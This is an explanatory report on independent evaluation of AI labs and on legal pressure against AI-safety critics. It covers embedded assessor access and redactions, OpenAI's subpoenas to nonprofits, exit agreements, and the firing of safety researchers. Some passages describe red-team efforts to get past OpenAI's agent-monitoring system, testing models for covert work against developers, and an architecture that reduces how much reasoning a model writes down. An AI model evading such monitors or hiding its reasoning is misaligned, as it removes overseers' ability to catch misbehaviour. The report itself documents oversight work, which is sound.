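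Anthropic's choice of Accenture, a consulting company, is harder to defend. Anthropic says evaluators should be independent and hold no equity in the company they evaluate. But it pays for Accenture's evaluation, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic concedes that there are no settled standards for funding this work.

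METR published its first results under the new terms on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

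METR was able to tell readers about the redactions and listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

The loss was greater because much of the hidden evidence was ambiguous. METR wrote that the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Readers can fairly trust a competent evaluator to report a clear measurement. But when the experts who saw the evidence are unsure what it means, other experts' interpretations would be especially useful, and those experts cannot see it.

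The arrangement did let METR contradict Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day, METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but added that they had plausibly already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The criticism was modest, but a company with full editorial control would have had an obvious reason to soften it.

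### OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI's first embedded exercise that autumn tested the system it uses to monitor its own agents for misbehaviour. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to get past it and found several new vulnerabilities. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share, as Hindustan Times reported in October. There is a good security reason to redact an unfixed vulnerability in a monitoring system, as with any software flaw. A METR employee had also found new vulnerabilities in a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic in March, so the discovery alone doesn't make OpenAI look worse than Anthropic.

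OpenAI announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that it would admit staff from four organisations. METR would look for misbehaviour in the model from OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and getting scores. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive people, would test whether models worked covertly against their developers. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, would check the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire would analyse models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to technical help than to outside scrutiny.

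Transluce's terms at OpenAI were tighter than METR's at Anthropic. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an unpaid six-week visit, starting in early December, by Transluce staff whom OpenAI must approve. Transluce can ask for more access and will publish which requests OpenAI granted or refused. But it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public would not learn from its report that one of those models was deceptive, even if the model was already doing important work inside OpenAI.

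The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. This provides a check on OpenAI's managers, though the committee is part of the organisation under evaluation.

OpenAI will host six people from Apollo Research for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that they can publicly explain the limits of their work. OpenAI may withhold information from them because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it agreed not to withhold anything merely because it was unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. That promise will be hard to enforce, because much of what would embarrass an AI company also involves its intellectual property.

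Apollo also cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it some other way. This rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but it also lets the company keep an employee's accurate account out of the report. Apollo may still report that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limited Apollo's conclusions.

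Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that assessors could not read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees at all. Even Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported both Von Arx's objections and OpenAI's reply.

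The first phase of OpenAI's outside evaluations does not deliver the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September, though OpenAI may well deepen them. Transluce says plainly that its own pilot does not provide such access. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work would be less expansive than METR had proposed. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but noted that none of them would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

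### The case for secrecy

An evaluator that works inside several competing companies poses an obvious risk of leaks. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR had non-public information from four competitors at once. Even a scrupulous researcher may find it hard to set aside one company's solution to a problem when talking to another company. Evaluators can also have weaker security than the companies. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed METR's systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

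In its note on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR defended some secrecy, calling it "very reasonable" for developers to review reports for intellectual property because this lets them share technical details they would otherwise withhold. An evaluator that promises confidentiality will usually learn more than one that doesn't, even if the public sees only part of what it learned.

Anthropic also argues that some of the information could help malicious actors, and that details about training and computing power are commercially sensitive. Its explanation for the November redactions deserves more attention, because helping other developers move faster could be dangerous as well as commercially harmful. Someone who thinks the AI race is already too fast should not want METR to publish information that would speed it up. But the same argument would justify hiding almost anything that gives a company an advantage,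 so it should carry more weight when an outsider agrees that the information is dangerous.

Model architectures are the hardest information to share safely. A competitor may profit from a new design without the code or the trained model, because learning that an approach works can save months of trying others. A company cannot undo such a leak and may never find out who was responsible. It is therefore reasonable to keep architectures from six outsiders, even if the company trusts all of them.

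But a model's architecture can also determine how well people can oversee it. In the summer of 2026, some AI company employees discussed efforts to build models that reason for longer while writing down fewer of their steps. The Information, a technology news site, later claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used such a technique. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the report "confused", though he shared the concern about a race towards models that nobody can monitor. An evaluator who knows nothing about a model's design can still read its chain of thought and test whether it matches what the model does, but will find it much harder to tell how much reasoning the model never wrote down.

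Evaluators may not need the whole design to tell whether a new model can do more unwritten reasoning than the last one. A company could show the relevant part to one or two people under stricter rules and let them publish only the answer. The design could still leak, but the risk would be much lower than if a whole team saw the architecture.

### Whether this work is independent

Critics usually object that METR cannot be independent of companies that choose whether to admit it, what it may examine and whether to invite it back. METR has conceded much of this in the notes to its reports. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, it said that it still stood by its claims and conclusions, and that the study had involved more access and editorial independence than earlier outside evaluations.

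Both sides can be right, because METR is vouching for what it published, while the objection is mainly about what it left out or never got to see. An evaluation could be accurate in every sentence and still give readers too favourable an impression.

METR is right that access has improved. In 2023 it tested an unfinished GPT-4 and had no right to publish. By late 2026 its staff had desks at Anthropic and could publish a conclusion that Anthropic might have preferred to avoid. This is good evidence that METR was not simply repeating the company's views. A harder test would come if METR reached an alarming conclusion just before a major release, when a delay could cost the company a lot of money.

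The improvements also depend on the companies' continued consent. The White House accord they signed in September commits them to outside evaluation but is voluntary. OpenAI could decline to renew METR's access next year, and METR would have no way to force a renewal.

### What air accident investigators can do

In the US, a company involved in an air accident cannot choose its investigator. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, can subpoena documents and testimony, enter the site and inspect records. It decides which earlier events matter, so an airline could not limit the investigation to the events of a single week.

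The NTSB still needs help from the companies it investigates, because aircraft manufacturers usually understand their products better than anyone else. It admits them to the investigation as "parties" that supply experts and information. They can propose findings, but the NTSB writes the report. In 2024, Boeing gave journalists non-public details of the NTSB's investigation into a panel that had blown off a 737 MAX 9 in flight. In response, the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to the information the agency was gathering. In outside evaluations of AI, by contrast, the company can cut off the evaluator's access for disclosing information.

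US law also limits what the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can disclose when it investigates air accidents. The law restricts its disclosure of trade secrets and bars it from releasing cockpit voice recordings, though it publishes the relevant parts as transcripts. Before disclosing a trade secret to protect public safety, the NTSB normally has to let the company comment, but the agency makes the decision. AI evaluations could use a similar process without a new subpoena power if companies agreed to let an outside arbiter rule on disputed redactions.

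The comparison is limited because the NTSB mostly works after something has gone wrong, while embedded evaluators are supposed to find problems before they cause harm. The NTSB also cannot force anyone to adopt its safety recommendations.

Anthropic prefers to compare the METR researchers to the inspectors whom regulators station in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR has one advantage over these inspectors, because it can publish, while US bank examination reports are normally confidential. But a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot tell its inspectors to leave or keep them away from the part of the business it considers most valuable.

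California's lawsuit may reveal some evidence OpenAI withheld from METR, because a court can order the company to produce documents. But a lawsuit also gives a company strong reasons to admit as little as possible. Congress reduced that problem for air accidents by barring NTSB reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. AI companies have no similar protection when they let METR publish what went wrong.

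## Subpoenas and lawsuits against critics

A company that is already in court can subpoena documents from its critics. In 2025, while Elon Musk was suing OpenAI, the company sent such subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised its plans to restructure.

### How a third-party subpoena works

Before a US civil case goes to trial, each side collects evidence in a stage called discovery. In federal cases, Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets either side subpoena evidence from people and organisations outside the case. A lawyer for one side can fill in the subpoena form, sign it as an officer of the court and have it delivered without a judge's prior approval.

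Documents demanded by subpoena have to be relevant to a claim or defence in the case, and the request has to be proportionate to what the case needs. Relevance is usually easy to show, because a document can be relevant without proving anything by itself. Proportionality is more open to dispute, because a judge considers how much is at stake, how useful the documents are likely to be, what it would cost to find them and whether they are easier to get from someone else. The lawyer who issues the subpoena must also take reasonable steps to avoid imposing undue burden or expense on the recipient.

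A recipient who thinks a request goes too far can send the lawyer written objections, normally within 14 days, and then withhold the disputed documents unless the other side gets a court order for their release. The recipient can also go to court first and ask a judge to quash the subpoena. According to a 2026 federal court order published by FindLaw, the judge must quash or narrow a subpoena that allows too little time, demands privileged material or imposes an undue burden. The judge can also issue a protective order, for example to limit who may read the documents. A recipient who ignores a subpoena risks punishment for contempt of court.

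Both sides of a subpoena dispute can ask a court to intervene. In a lawsuit over dismissals at Twitter after Elon Musk bought it, several of Musk's advisers asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware to quash subpoenas, arguing that the parties to the lawsuit were a better source. The plaintiffs responded by asking the court to enforce the subpoenas.

The First Amendment gives advocacy groups some extra protection. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that anyone seeking a political campaign's internal messages must show that the messages are highly relevant, that the request is carefully tailored and that the information is not available elsewhere.

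The recipient of a subpoena can spend a lot of money even if it never hands over any documents. It needs a lawyer to work out which requests it has to obey and must stop deleting messages that might be relevant. If a nonprofit has 20,000 messages that mention a company, and a reviewer reads 50 an hour at $300 an hour, reading them all would take 400 hours and cost $120,000. The Midas Project, one of the groups OpenAI subpoenaed, had brought in less than $75,000 the year before.

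In *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025), James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, says that fighting such subpoenas in court would cost about as much as answering them. A letter of objection is much cheaper, but the company may still pursue the subpoena after the nonprofit sends one.

### Musk's lawsuit and his takeover bid

Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, gave it $38 million in its early years and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business without his knowledge, and asked the court to halt OpenAI's restructuring during the case. Encode, an AI policy group, supported some of his arguments in an amicus brief, a filing in which an outsider advises the court on a legal question. The court refused Musk's request, calling the relief he wanted "extraordinary and rarely granted" in its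 *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*.

In February 2025 Musk led a $97.4 billion bid to buy OpenAI. OpenAI called the bid a sham meant to damage it and made counterclaims against him. In August the judge ruled that Musk had to face the counterclaims, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's lawyers try to block OpenAI's bid to obtain Meta documents* (2025). If Musk had secretly paid people to attack OpenAI, evidence of the payments could now help OpenAI prove its counterclaims.

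OpenAI also had some reason to think that Musk recruited allies. According to court filings, he had approached Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about financing the takeover (Fortune, 2026). Neither Zuckerberg nor Meta joined the bid. OpenAI subpoenaed Meta as well, but Meta objected that its communications had little relevance and that OpenAI should ask the companies that did join the bid (Rogelberg, 2025).

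### The seven nonprofits

The seven groups had all criticised OpenAI, but their connections to Musk and his lawsuit varied. The most obvious connection would have been an amicus brief. Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI, checked four of the groups and said only Encode had filed one. *OpenAI #15*, by thezvi, reproduces his analysis. Page was not neutral, since he had worked with several of the groups on an open letter against the restructuring, but anyone can check his claim against court filings.

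| Nonprofit | What it had done | Connection to Musk or his lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Encode | Backed open letters about the restructuring, worked on SB 53 | Filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments |
| The Midas Project | Co-published *The OpenAI Files*, a critical report, and organised an open letter | Filed no brief |
| Ekō | Campaigned to protect OpenAI's nonprofit mission | Filed no brief |
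| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | Backed an open letter against the restructuring | Filed no brief |
| Future of Life Institute | Campaigned against large-scale risks from AI | Musk gave it $10 million in 2015 |
| San Francisco Foundation | Asked California's attorney general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets | Had told OpenAI that it had no relationship with Musk |
| Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity | Opposed the restructuring | OpenAI suspected a link because of who owned its chair's house |

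Musk's donation to the Future of Life Institute was public and predated OpenAI, but it helps explain why OpenAI asked Encode about its contacts with the institute as well as with Musk. OpenAI had much weaker evidence of a link between Musk and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity. The coalition's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The owners, an elderly couple, explained that the street used to be called Tesla Street, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

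### What OpenAI asked for

*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reported that in early August OpenAI served one subpoena on Encode and another on its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, personally. A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's subpoena as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner.

OpenAI made nine requests to Encode. Five concerned dealings with Musk, and some of these also named Meta, Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute. A sixth concerned attempts to buy OpenAI. In the other three, which did not depend on any link to a competitor, OpenAI requested the name of every donor to Encode, with the date and amount of each gift; all documents about OpenAI's governance or structure; and all documents about SB 53, California's AI safety law, or the bill's "potential impact on OpenAI".

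Encode was still lobbying for SB 53 at the time. Answering that last request in full would have shown OpenAI which legislators and former OpenAI employees Encode was talking to. OpenAI reportedly also asked Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology about two other California bills, one on AI safety and one that might have blocked the restructuring.

In its subpoenas to the Midas Project and its founder, Tyler Johnston, on 19 August, OpenAI asked for all the group's funding sources and everything it had about OpenAI's governance and potential investors. The subpoenas did not mention SB 53. Johnston said OpenAI was in effect asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public the group had spoken to about the restructuring. *The OpenAI Files* drew on confidential conversations with former employees, so full compliance would have identified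 some of them to the company they had criticised.

### OpenAI's defence

Calvin described the subpoenas publicly in October 2025, after the governor signed SB 53. He accused OpenAI of using the Musk lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied the same day.

Kwon said that Musk was trying to damage OpenAI for his own financial benefit, and that Encode had been one of the first outsiders to file a brief supporting him. He found it odd for a safety group to side with Musk, and said Encode had not fully disclosed its funding. OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind the brief. Kwon argued that an organisation that involves itself in a lawsuit should expect to face the ordinary legal process.

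He said that a subpoena is not an accusation and that a recipient without relevant documents can say so. He said lawyers routinely ask for "all" documents and then negotiate over what the recipient will produce, so critics were reading too much into the word. He denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it had only proposed ways to make the bill consistent with other standards. He also said the deputy's visit should not have surprised Calvin because, as he understood it, someone had called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time.

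When people asked about the Midas Project, Kwon said that several organisations, some newly formed, had campaigned for Musk's position after he sued. OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary had earlier accused the groups of dodging questions about whether their backers held stakes in competitors worth billions of dollars.

This argument has some merit. A judge had allowed OpenAI's counterclaims, and a billionaire who wanted to hurt a company could well hide behind small nonprofits. Third-party subpoenas were also common in the case. *Musk Accuses OpenAI Ex-Exec Of Subpoena 'Cat And Mouse'* (Eslinger, 2025) reports that Musk's side tried eleven times to deliver one to OpenAI's former interim chief executive before the court let it use FedEx. But she had helped run OpenAI and could testify about how it made decisions. The court could not learn much about Musk from Encode's lobbying records unless he was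 involved in the lobbying.

Kwon's argument about the brief also applies only to Encode, since the other groups had not filed one. To justify scrutinising them, he had to rely on their having sided with Musk against the restructuring, but many people opposed it for reasons unrelated to Musk. Page pointed out that Delaware's attorney general had also filed an amicus brief.

### The recipients' answers

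Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode and that the two had never spoken. Encode sent OpenAI a formal objection and refused to produce any documents. In *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, Goldman (2025) quotes Calvin as saying that OpenAI had "not said anything since." According to Page, Encode's brief already included information about its funding.

Johnston said OpenAI had never asked him about Musk's money, and that he would happily have answered "man I wish". Kwon called the Midas Project newly formed, and its founding roughly coincided with Musk's first lawsuit, in early 2024. The timing is weak evidence of a link, since a dispute that attracts one critic often attracts others. The San Francisco Foundation met OpenAI's representatives months before receiving its subpoena and told them it had no financial or other relationship with Musk.

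These denials come from people with an obvious reason to make them, but lying in most of them would have been risky because Musk's bank records or an email could have exposed it later in the case.

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote on X about the subpoenas that "this doesn't seem great", and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so. He agreed that Musk was out to get the company and that OpenAI had a rational interest in AI regulation, but he objected that OpenAI must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". It was unusual for a senior employee to criticise his company's legal tactics while it was still defending them, though he did not call the subpoenas unlawful.

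### The insurers

After the subpoenas, Johnston tried to buy insurance against legal costs, but he told Field that every insurer he approached refused. At least one said it was worried about the dispute between OpenAI and Musk.

This is Johnston's account, and some insurers might have refused a tiny organisation that accuses large companies of misconduct even without a subpoena. Still, one explicit refusal is better evidence than timing alone. The subpoena could have had this effect without OpenAI intending it or knowing about it, because an insurer sees only that a small client is in a dispute with a very rich company and might soon need expensive lawyers.

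A watchdog without insurance has to weigh each accusation it publishes against the cost of defending it. Johnston kept publishing, and the following February the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. Encode had volunteer lawyers, who Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. A group with neither insurance nor free lawyers might reasonably choose to criticise a different company.

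### What the court record shows

In late August 2025, the magistrate judge handling discovery in Musk's case blocked OpenAI from gathering more evidence about the takeover bid, including Meta's possible role in it. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that this evidence would have to wait. The court had earlier allowed some of this discovery but reconsidered after seeing how much OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening" (quoted in Field).

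The ruling was about the bid, though critics took it as a rebuke for the subpoenas to nonprofits. It weakened the case for OpenAI's request for Encode's documents on the bid and for some of its questions about Meta, but it did not decide whether OpenAI could ask about donors or SB 53. It should also have made OpenAI more careful, yet the Future of Life Institute received its subpoena on 2 October, about five weeks later.

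The public record contains no decision on Encode's objections. Kwon said Encode's lawyer had denied having some of the material and refused to respond to other requests, that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered, and that discovery had closed. OpenAI could have asked a court to order Encode to answer. Encode produced nothing, and Johnston said he had so far avoided handing over everything OpenAI wanted from the Midas Project.

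OpenAI has not published evidence that Musk paid for any of the seven nonprofits' campaigns against it. On its website, OpenAI still accuses Musk of running a smear campaign through intermediaries and of coordinating with Zuckerberg. Even if both are true, they do not show that he funded the nonprofits.

Musk lost the main case on 18 May 2026. AP's *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI* (2026) reported that, after a three-week trial, an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted its verdict. The jury answered only questions about the time limits, according to The Decoder (2026), so it never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. IBTimes' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) explains that the limits depended on whether the harm to Musk came before dates in 2021 and 2022. Encode's papers on a 2025 bill could hardly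 have helped to show that, but OpenAI could not have known the previous summer that the case would depend on those dates. Musk promised to appeal.

### Suspicion, intimidation or careless lawyers

OpenAI's suspicion of Musk explains why it sent subpoenas and accounts for most of the nine requests to Encode, but it does not explain the request for everything about SB 53. Kwon is right that lawyers start broad and expect to negotiate. But OpenAI's request gave Musk's involvement in SB 53 as an example of what the company wanted, so its lawyers had thought of that narrower question and could just as easily have asked only that.

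Calvin says OpenAI sent the subpoenas to frighten its critics. OpenAI sent them while legislators were considering SB 53 and the attorneys general of California and Delaware were considering the restructuring, and it had some delivered to people's homes. The timing and the home deliveries fit his explanation, though the Musk case had deadlines that summer that could also explain the timing. Nobody has published a document or testimony showing that OpenAI's leaders meant to intimidate anyone.

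Timothy Lee, a journalist who has covered such cases for 20 years, said he had never heard of a company behaving like this. He suggested that OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, thought it "extremely hyperbolic" to call the subpoenas a scorched-earth tactic. Lee's suggestion is plausible for August, when few people at OpenAI may have read the requests. But it can't excuse Kwon's defence of them as routine in October, when he had the full text in front of him.

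The most likely explanation is that OpenAI sincerely suspected Musk and either did not care that checking would burden the groups or welcomed it. It could instead have asked each group one question about Musk's money, or offered to pay the legal fees, which Grimmelmann said would have shown good faith. The requests for all donors and all documents about SB 53 were disproportionate even if the suspicion was honest, but the charge of deliberate intimidation remains unproven.

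The argument about OpenAI's motives also drew attention away from what the groups had been saying. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation complained that the public got "a story about the subpoenas" instead of one about who would control OpenAI's charitable assets.

### X sues a critic

Musk's social media company, X Corp., went further than OpenAI by suing a critic, the nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), in July 2023. The lawsuit concerned X's moderation of posts, not AI, and began before xAI bought X in 2025. CCDH had published studies reporting that antisemitic and anti-Muslim hate speech increased after Musk took over the platform. X blamed CCDH for "tens of millions of dollars" in lost advertising revenue, according to YubaNet.

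X accused CCDH of picking posts selectively to make the platform look worse than it was. Its lawsuit claimed that CCDH had broken the platform's terms of service by collecting posts with automated software, and had accessed data through another organisation's login. X also sued under the federal anti-hacking law. It did not sue for defamation, which would have required it to prove that CCDH had published something false. AI researchers accept similar terms of service, so they could face similar claims.

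CCDH filed one motion to dismiss the case for failing to state a valid claim and another under California's anti-SLAPP law (SLAPP stands for "strategic lawsuit against public participation"). Judge Charles Breyer granted both on 25 March 2024 in *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate Ltd*. He wrote that the "case is about punishing the Defendants for their speech" (quoted in The Nightly, *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk's X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*).

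In a post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Gurakar and a co-author welcomed the decision as recognising a right to criticise platforms without fear of retaliatory lawsuits. Their reading is a little optimistic, because one trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts. X also appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which could overturn Breyer's decision. CCDH still spent almost eight months as the defendant in a lawsuit that could have bankrupted it.

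### What an anti-SLAPP law can and cannot stop

California's anti-SLAPP law lets a defendant file a motion to strike a claim. The defendant must first show that the claim arises from speech or petitioning on a public issue. The judge then strikes the claim unless the plaintiff shows a reasonable chance of winning. A defendant who succeeds can usually recover legal fees from the plaintiff. The law also pauses discovery while the judge considers the motion, though federal courts do not always apply this pause.

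There is no federal anti-SLAPP law, and it is disputed whether state anti-SLAPP laws apply in federal court. In October 2025, the Ninth Circuit ruled in *Gopher Media v. Melone* that defendants in federal court can no longer immediately appeal when they lose a motion under California's law. *Ninth Circuit Holds that Anti-SLAPP Denials are Not Immediately Appealable* (Cahill, 2026) explains that the court ended this right because such a denial is not completely separate from the merits of the case. A critic whose motion fails may now have to defend the whole case before an appeals court looks at it. *Ninth Circuit Removes Right to Immediate Appeal* (Turner, Laidman and colleagues, 2025) notes that defendants can still use the law in federal court for now. The ruling would not have hurt CCDH, which won its motion.

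A motion to strike would not have helped Encode, because there was no claim against it to strike. A subpoena is a demand for evidence in somebody else's lawsuit. Encode could not ask the court to dismiss Musk's case against OpenAI or OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk. It could only object to each request on grounds of relevance, burden or the First Amendment.

Defendants can also recover their legal fees more easily than subpoena recipients can. If CCDH wins a lawsuit aimed at its speech, the law generally entitles it to its legal fees. A court can make a lawyer whose subpoena imposes an undue burden pay the recipient's costs, but the recipient must prove in court that the lawyer failed to take reasonable care. If the company doesn't respond after the recipient objects, as Calvin says OpenAI didn't, there may be no ruling to support a claim for costs.

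Defendants need more protection than subpoena recipients, because they can lose everything they own, while recipients usually lose time and legal fees. But a company that sues must state a claim and defend it before a judge, while its lawyers can send seven subpoenas without anyone's approval. Courts could reduce this imbalance by making whoever issues a subpoena pay a small nonprofit's reasonable costs by default. A company with real grounds for suspicion could easily afford that, and it would have a reason to ask only about the money it suspected.

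## Exit agreements, dismissals and whistleblower protection

An employer can fire a critic, and until 2024 OpenAI also claimed the power to take away equity that its former employees had already earned.

### Exit agreements

AI companies pay their staff partly in equity, which vests, or becomes the employee's own, in stages over several years. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI gave departing employees papers containing a lifelong non-disparagement agreement and a clause forbidding them to mention that the agreement existed. If they did not sign, OpenAI could cancel their vested equity. The equity did not trade on a stock exchange, so former employees could sell it only when the company organised a sale, and OpenAI could exclude them from those sales.

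Many employers offer severance pay in exchange for silence, and an employee who declines is no worse off than before the offer. OpenAI instead threatened to take back compensation it had already paid. Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign the exit agreement, stood to lose nearly $2 million, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

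The ban on mentioning the agreement also misled outsiders. When dozens of people leave a company and none criticises it, their silence is usually mild evidence that little is wrong there, but not if they may have signed away the right to criticise and cannot say so.

After Piper's report, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause allowing it should not have been in any document, and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI this power. The signature doesn't prove that he lied, because chief executives sign many papers they have not read closely, but he had the chance to find out. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from the non-disparagement agreements. In June, CNBC reported that OpenAI would also let them sell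 their equity on the same terms as current staff.

Anthropic also used non-disparagement agreements, as co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged on the online forum LessWrong in July 2024 after another user raised the matter. He said that Anthropic had never tied the agreements to vested equity, but had routinely included them in severance deals and in some contracts outside the US. He conceded that this conflicted with the company's mission and that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could reveal them. Anthropic had been removing the terms since 1 June, and it promised not to enforce the old ones against anyone who raised safety concerns. This promise is a little weaker than a release, because a former employee still has to guess whether Anthropic will agree that a complaint is about safety.

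The *Right to Warn* letter of June 2024 asked companies to end such agreements and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. It also asked them to let staff criticise them openly as long as trade secrets stayed protected, and not to retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. A company could reasonably hesitate over this last request, since the employee would decide whether the other routes had failed. The request for an independent organisation was more modest, and METR would have been an obvious candidate.

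### Leopold Aschenbrenner

In April 2024, a few weeks before the exit agreements became public, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its superalignment team, for allegedly leaking information. He gave his side on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in June, and thezvi collected the details in *OpenAI #8*, with the caveat that they were "according to Leopold".

Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo calling OpenAI's security far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets, and had shared it with some board members after a security incident. The company gave him a formal warning for this. The alleged leak involved a different document, about the safety measures that more advanced AI would need. He had sent it to three outside researchers for comment after removing what he thought was sensitive. When he asked what in it was confidential, he said, OpenAI pointed to a line about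 planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He also said OpenAI had told him that he was being fired, rather than just warned, because of the security memo.

If that last claim is accurate, OpenAI came close to admitting retaliation. OpenAI denied it, telling the New York Times that his security concerns had not led to his departure. Neither side has published a document that would settle the matter.

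### What Korbak, Balesni and Wang were working on

OpenAI dismissed three more safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni were known for arguing that companies should keep their models' chains of thought readable. They led a 2025 paper on the subject before either joined OpenAI. Its co-authors included Wang and senior people from four AI companies.

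GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, has a less informative chain of thought than earlier models. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that a language model normally passes information forward through a stack of layers, writes a token (a word or part of one) and starts again. Astra uses recurrent depth, which sends information from a later layer back to an earlier one, so the model can do more work before it writes anything. A model with 100 layers that runs through them twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200, and it would need less memory.

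In its system card, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in Astra. In an independent test that Understanding AI cites, Astra's odds of solving a reasoning task with no chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model. For example, if the next best model solved 20% of such tasks, Astra would solve about 68%. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered that the depth of computation behind each of Astra's tokens was still within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Critics, including the three researchers, worried more about what later models would do with the same technique.

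During the summer Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel that included Pachocki. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he said he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. Hindustan Times reports that he also shared a version with Greenblatt, after removing company secrets and getting OpenAI's permission to speak with him about it.

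METR had brought in Greenblatt for its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for that inquiry. The two communicated through OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety research could keep up, and she signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July.

Two of the three therefore had good professional reasons to talk to Greenblatt. But they were discussing the readability of chains of thought, which depends on a model's internal design, and OpenAI guarded that design more closely than almost anything else. It would be difficult to discuss the risk usefully without touching on that design.

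### The leak inquiry

On 1 September The Information published its story about Astra's new technique, and within weeks an OpenAI official announced an investigation into the leak. OpenAI's security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the team suspected Greenblatt of passing on the secret and wanted to read his Signal messages with the researchers. Some of the researchers had set those chats to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them.

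Greenblatt denies giving The Information anything confidential, and told the Wall Street Journal that he never shares confidential information with reporters. METR has since hired him. METR depends on companies trusting it with their secrets, so hiring him would have been a large risk if it thought he had leaked. But METR may know no more about the leak than anyone else.

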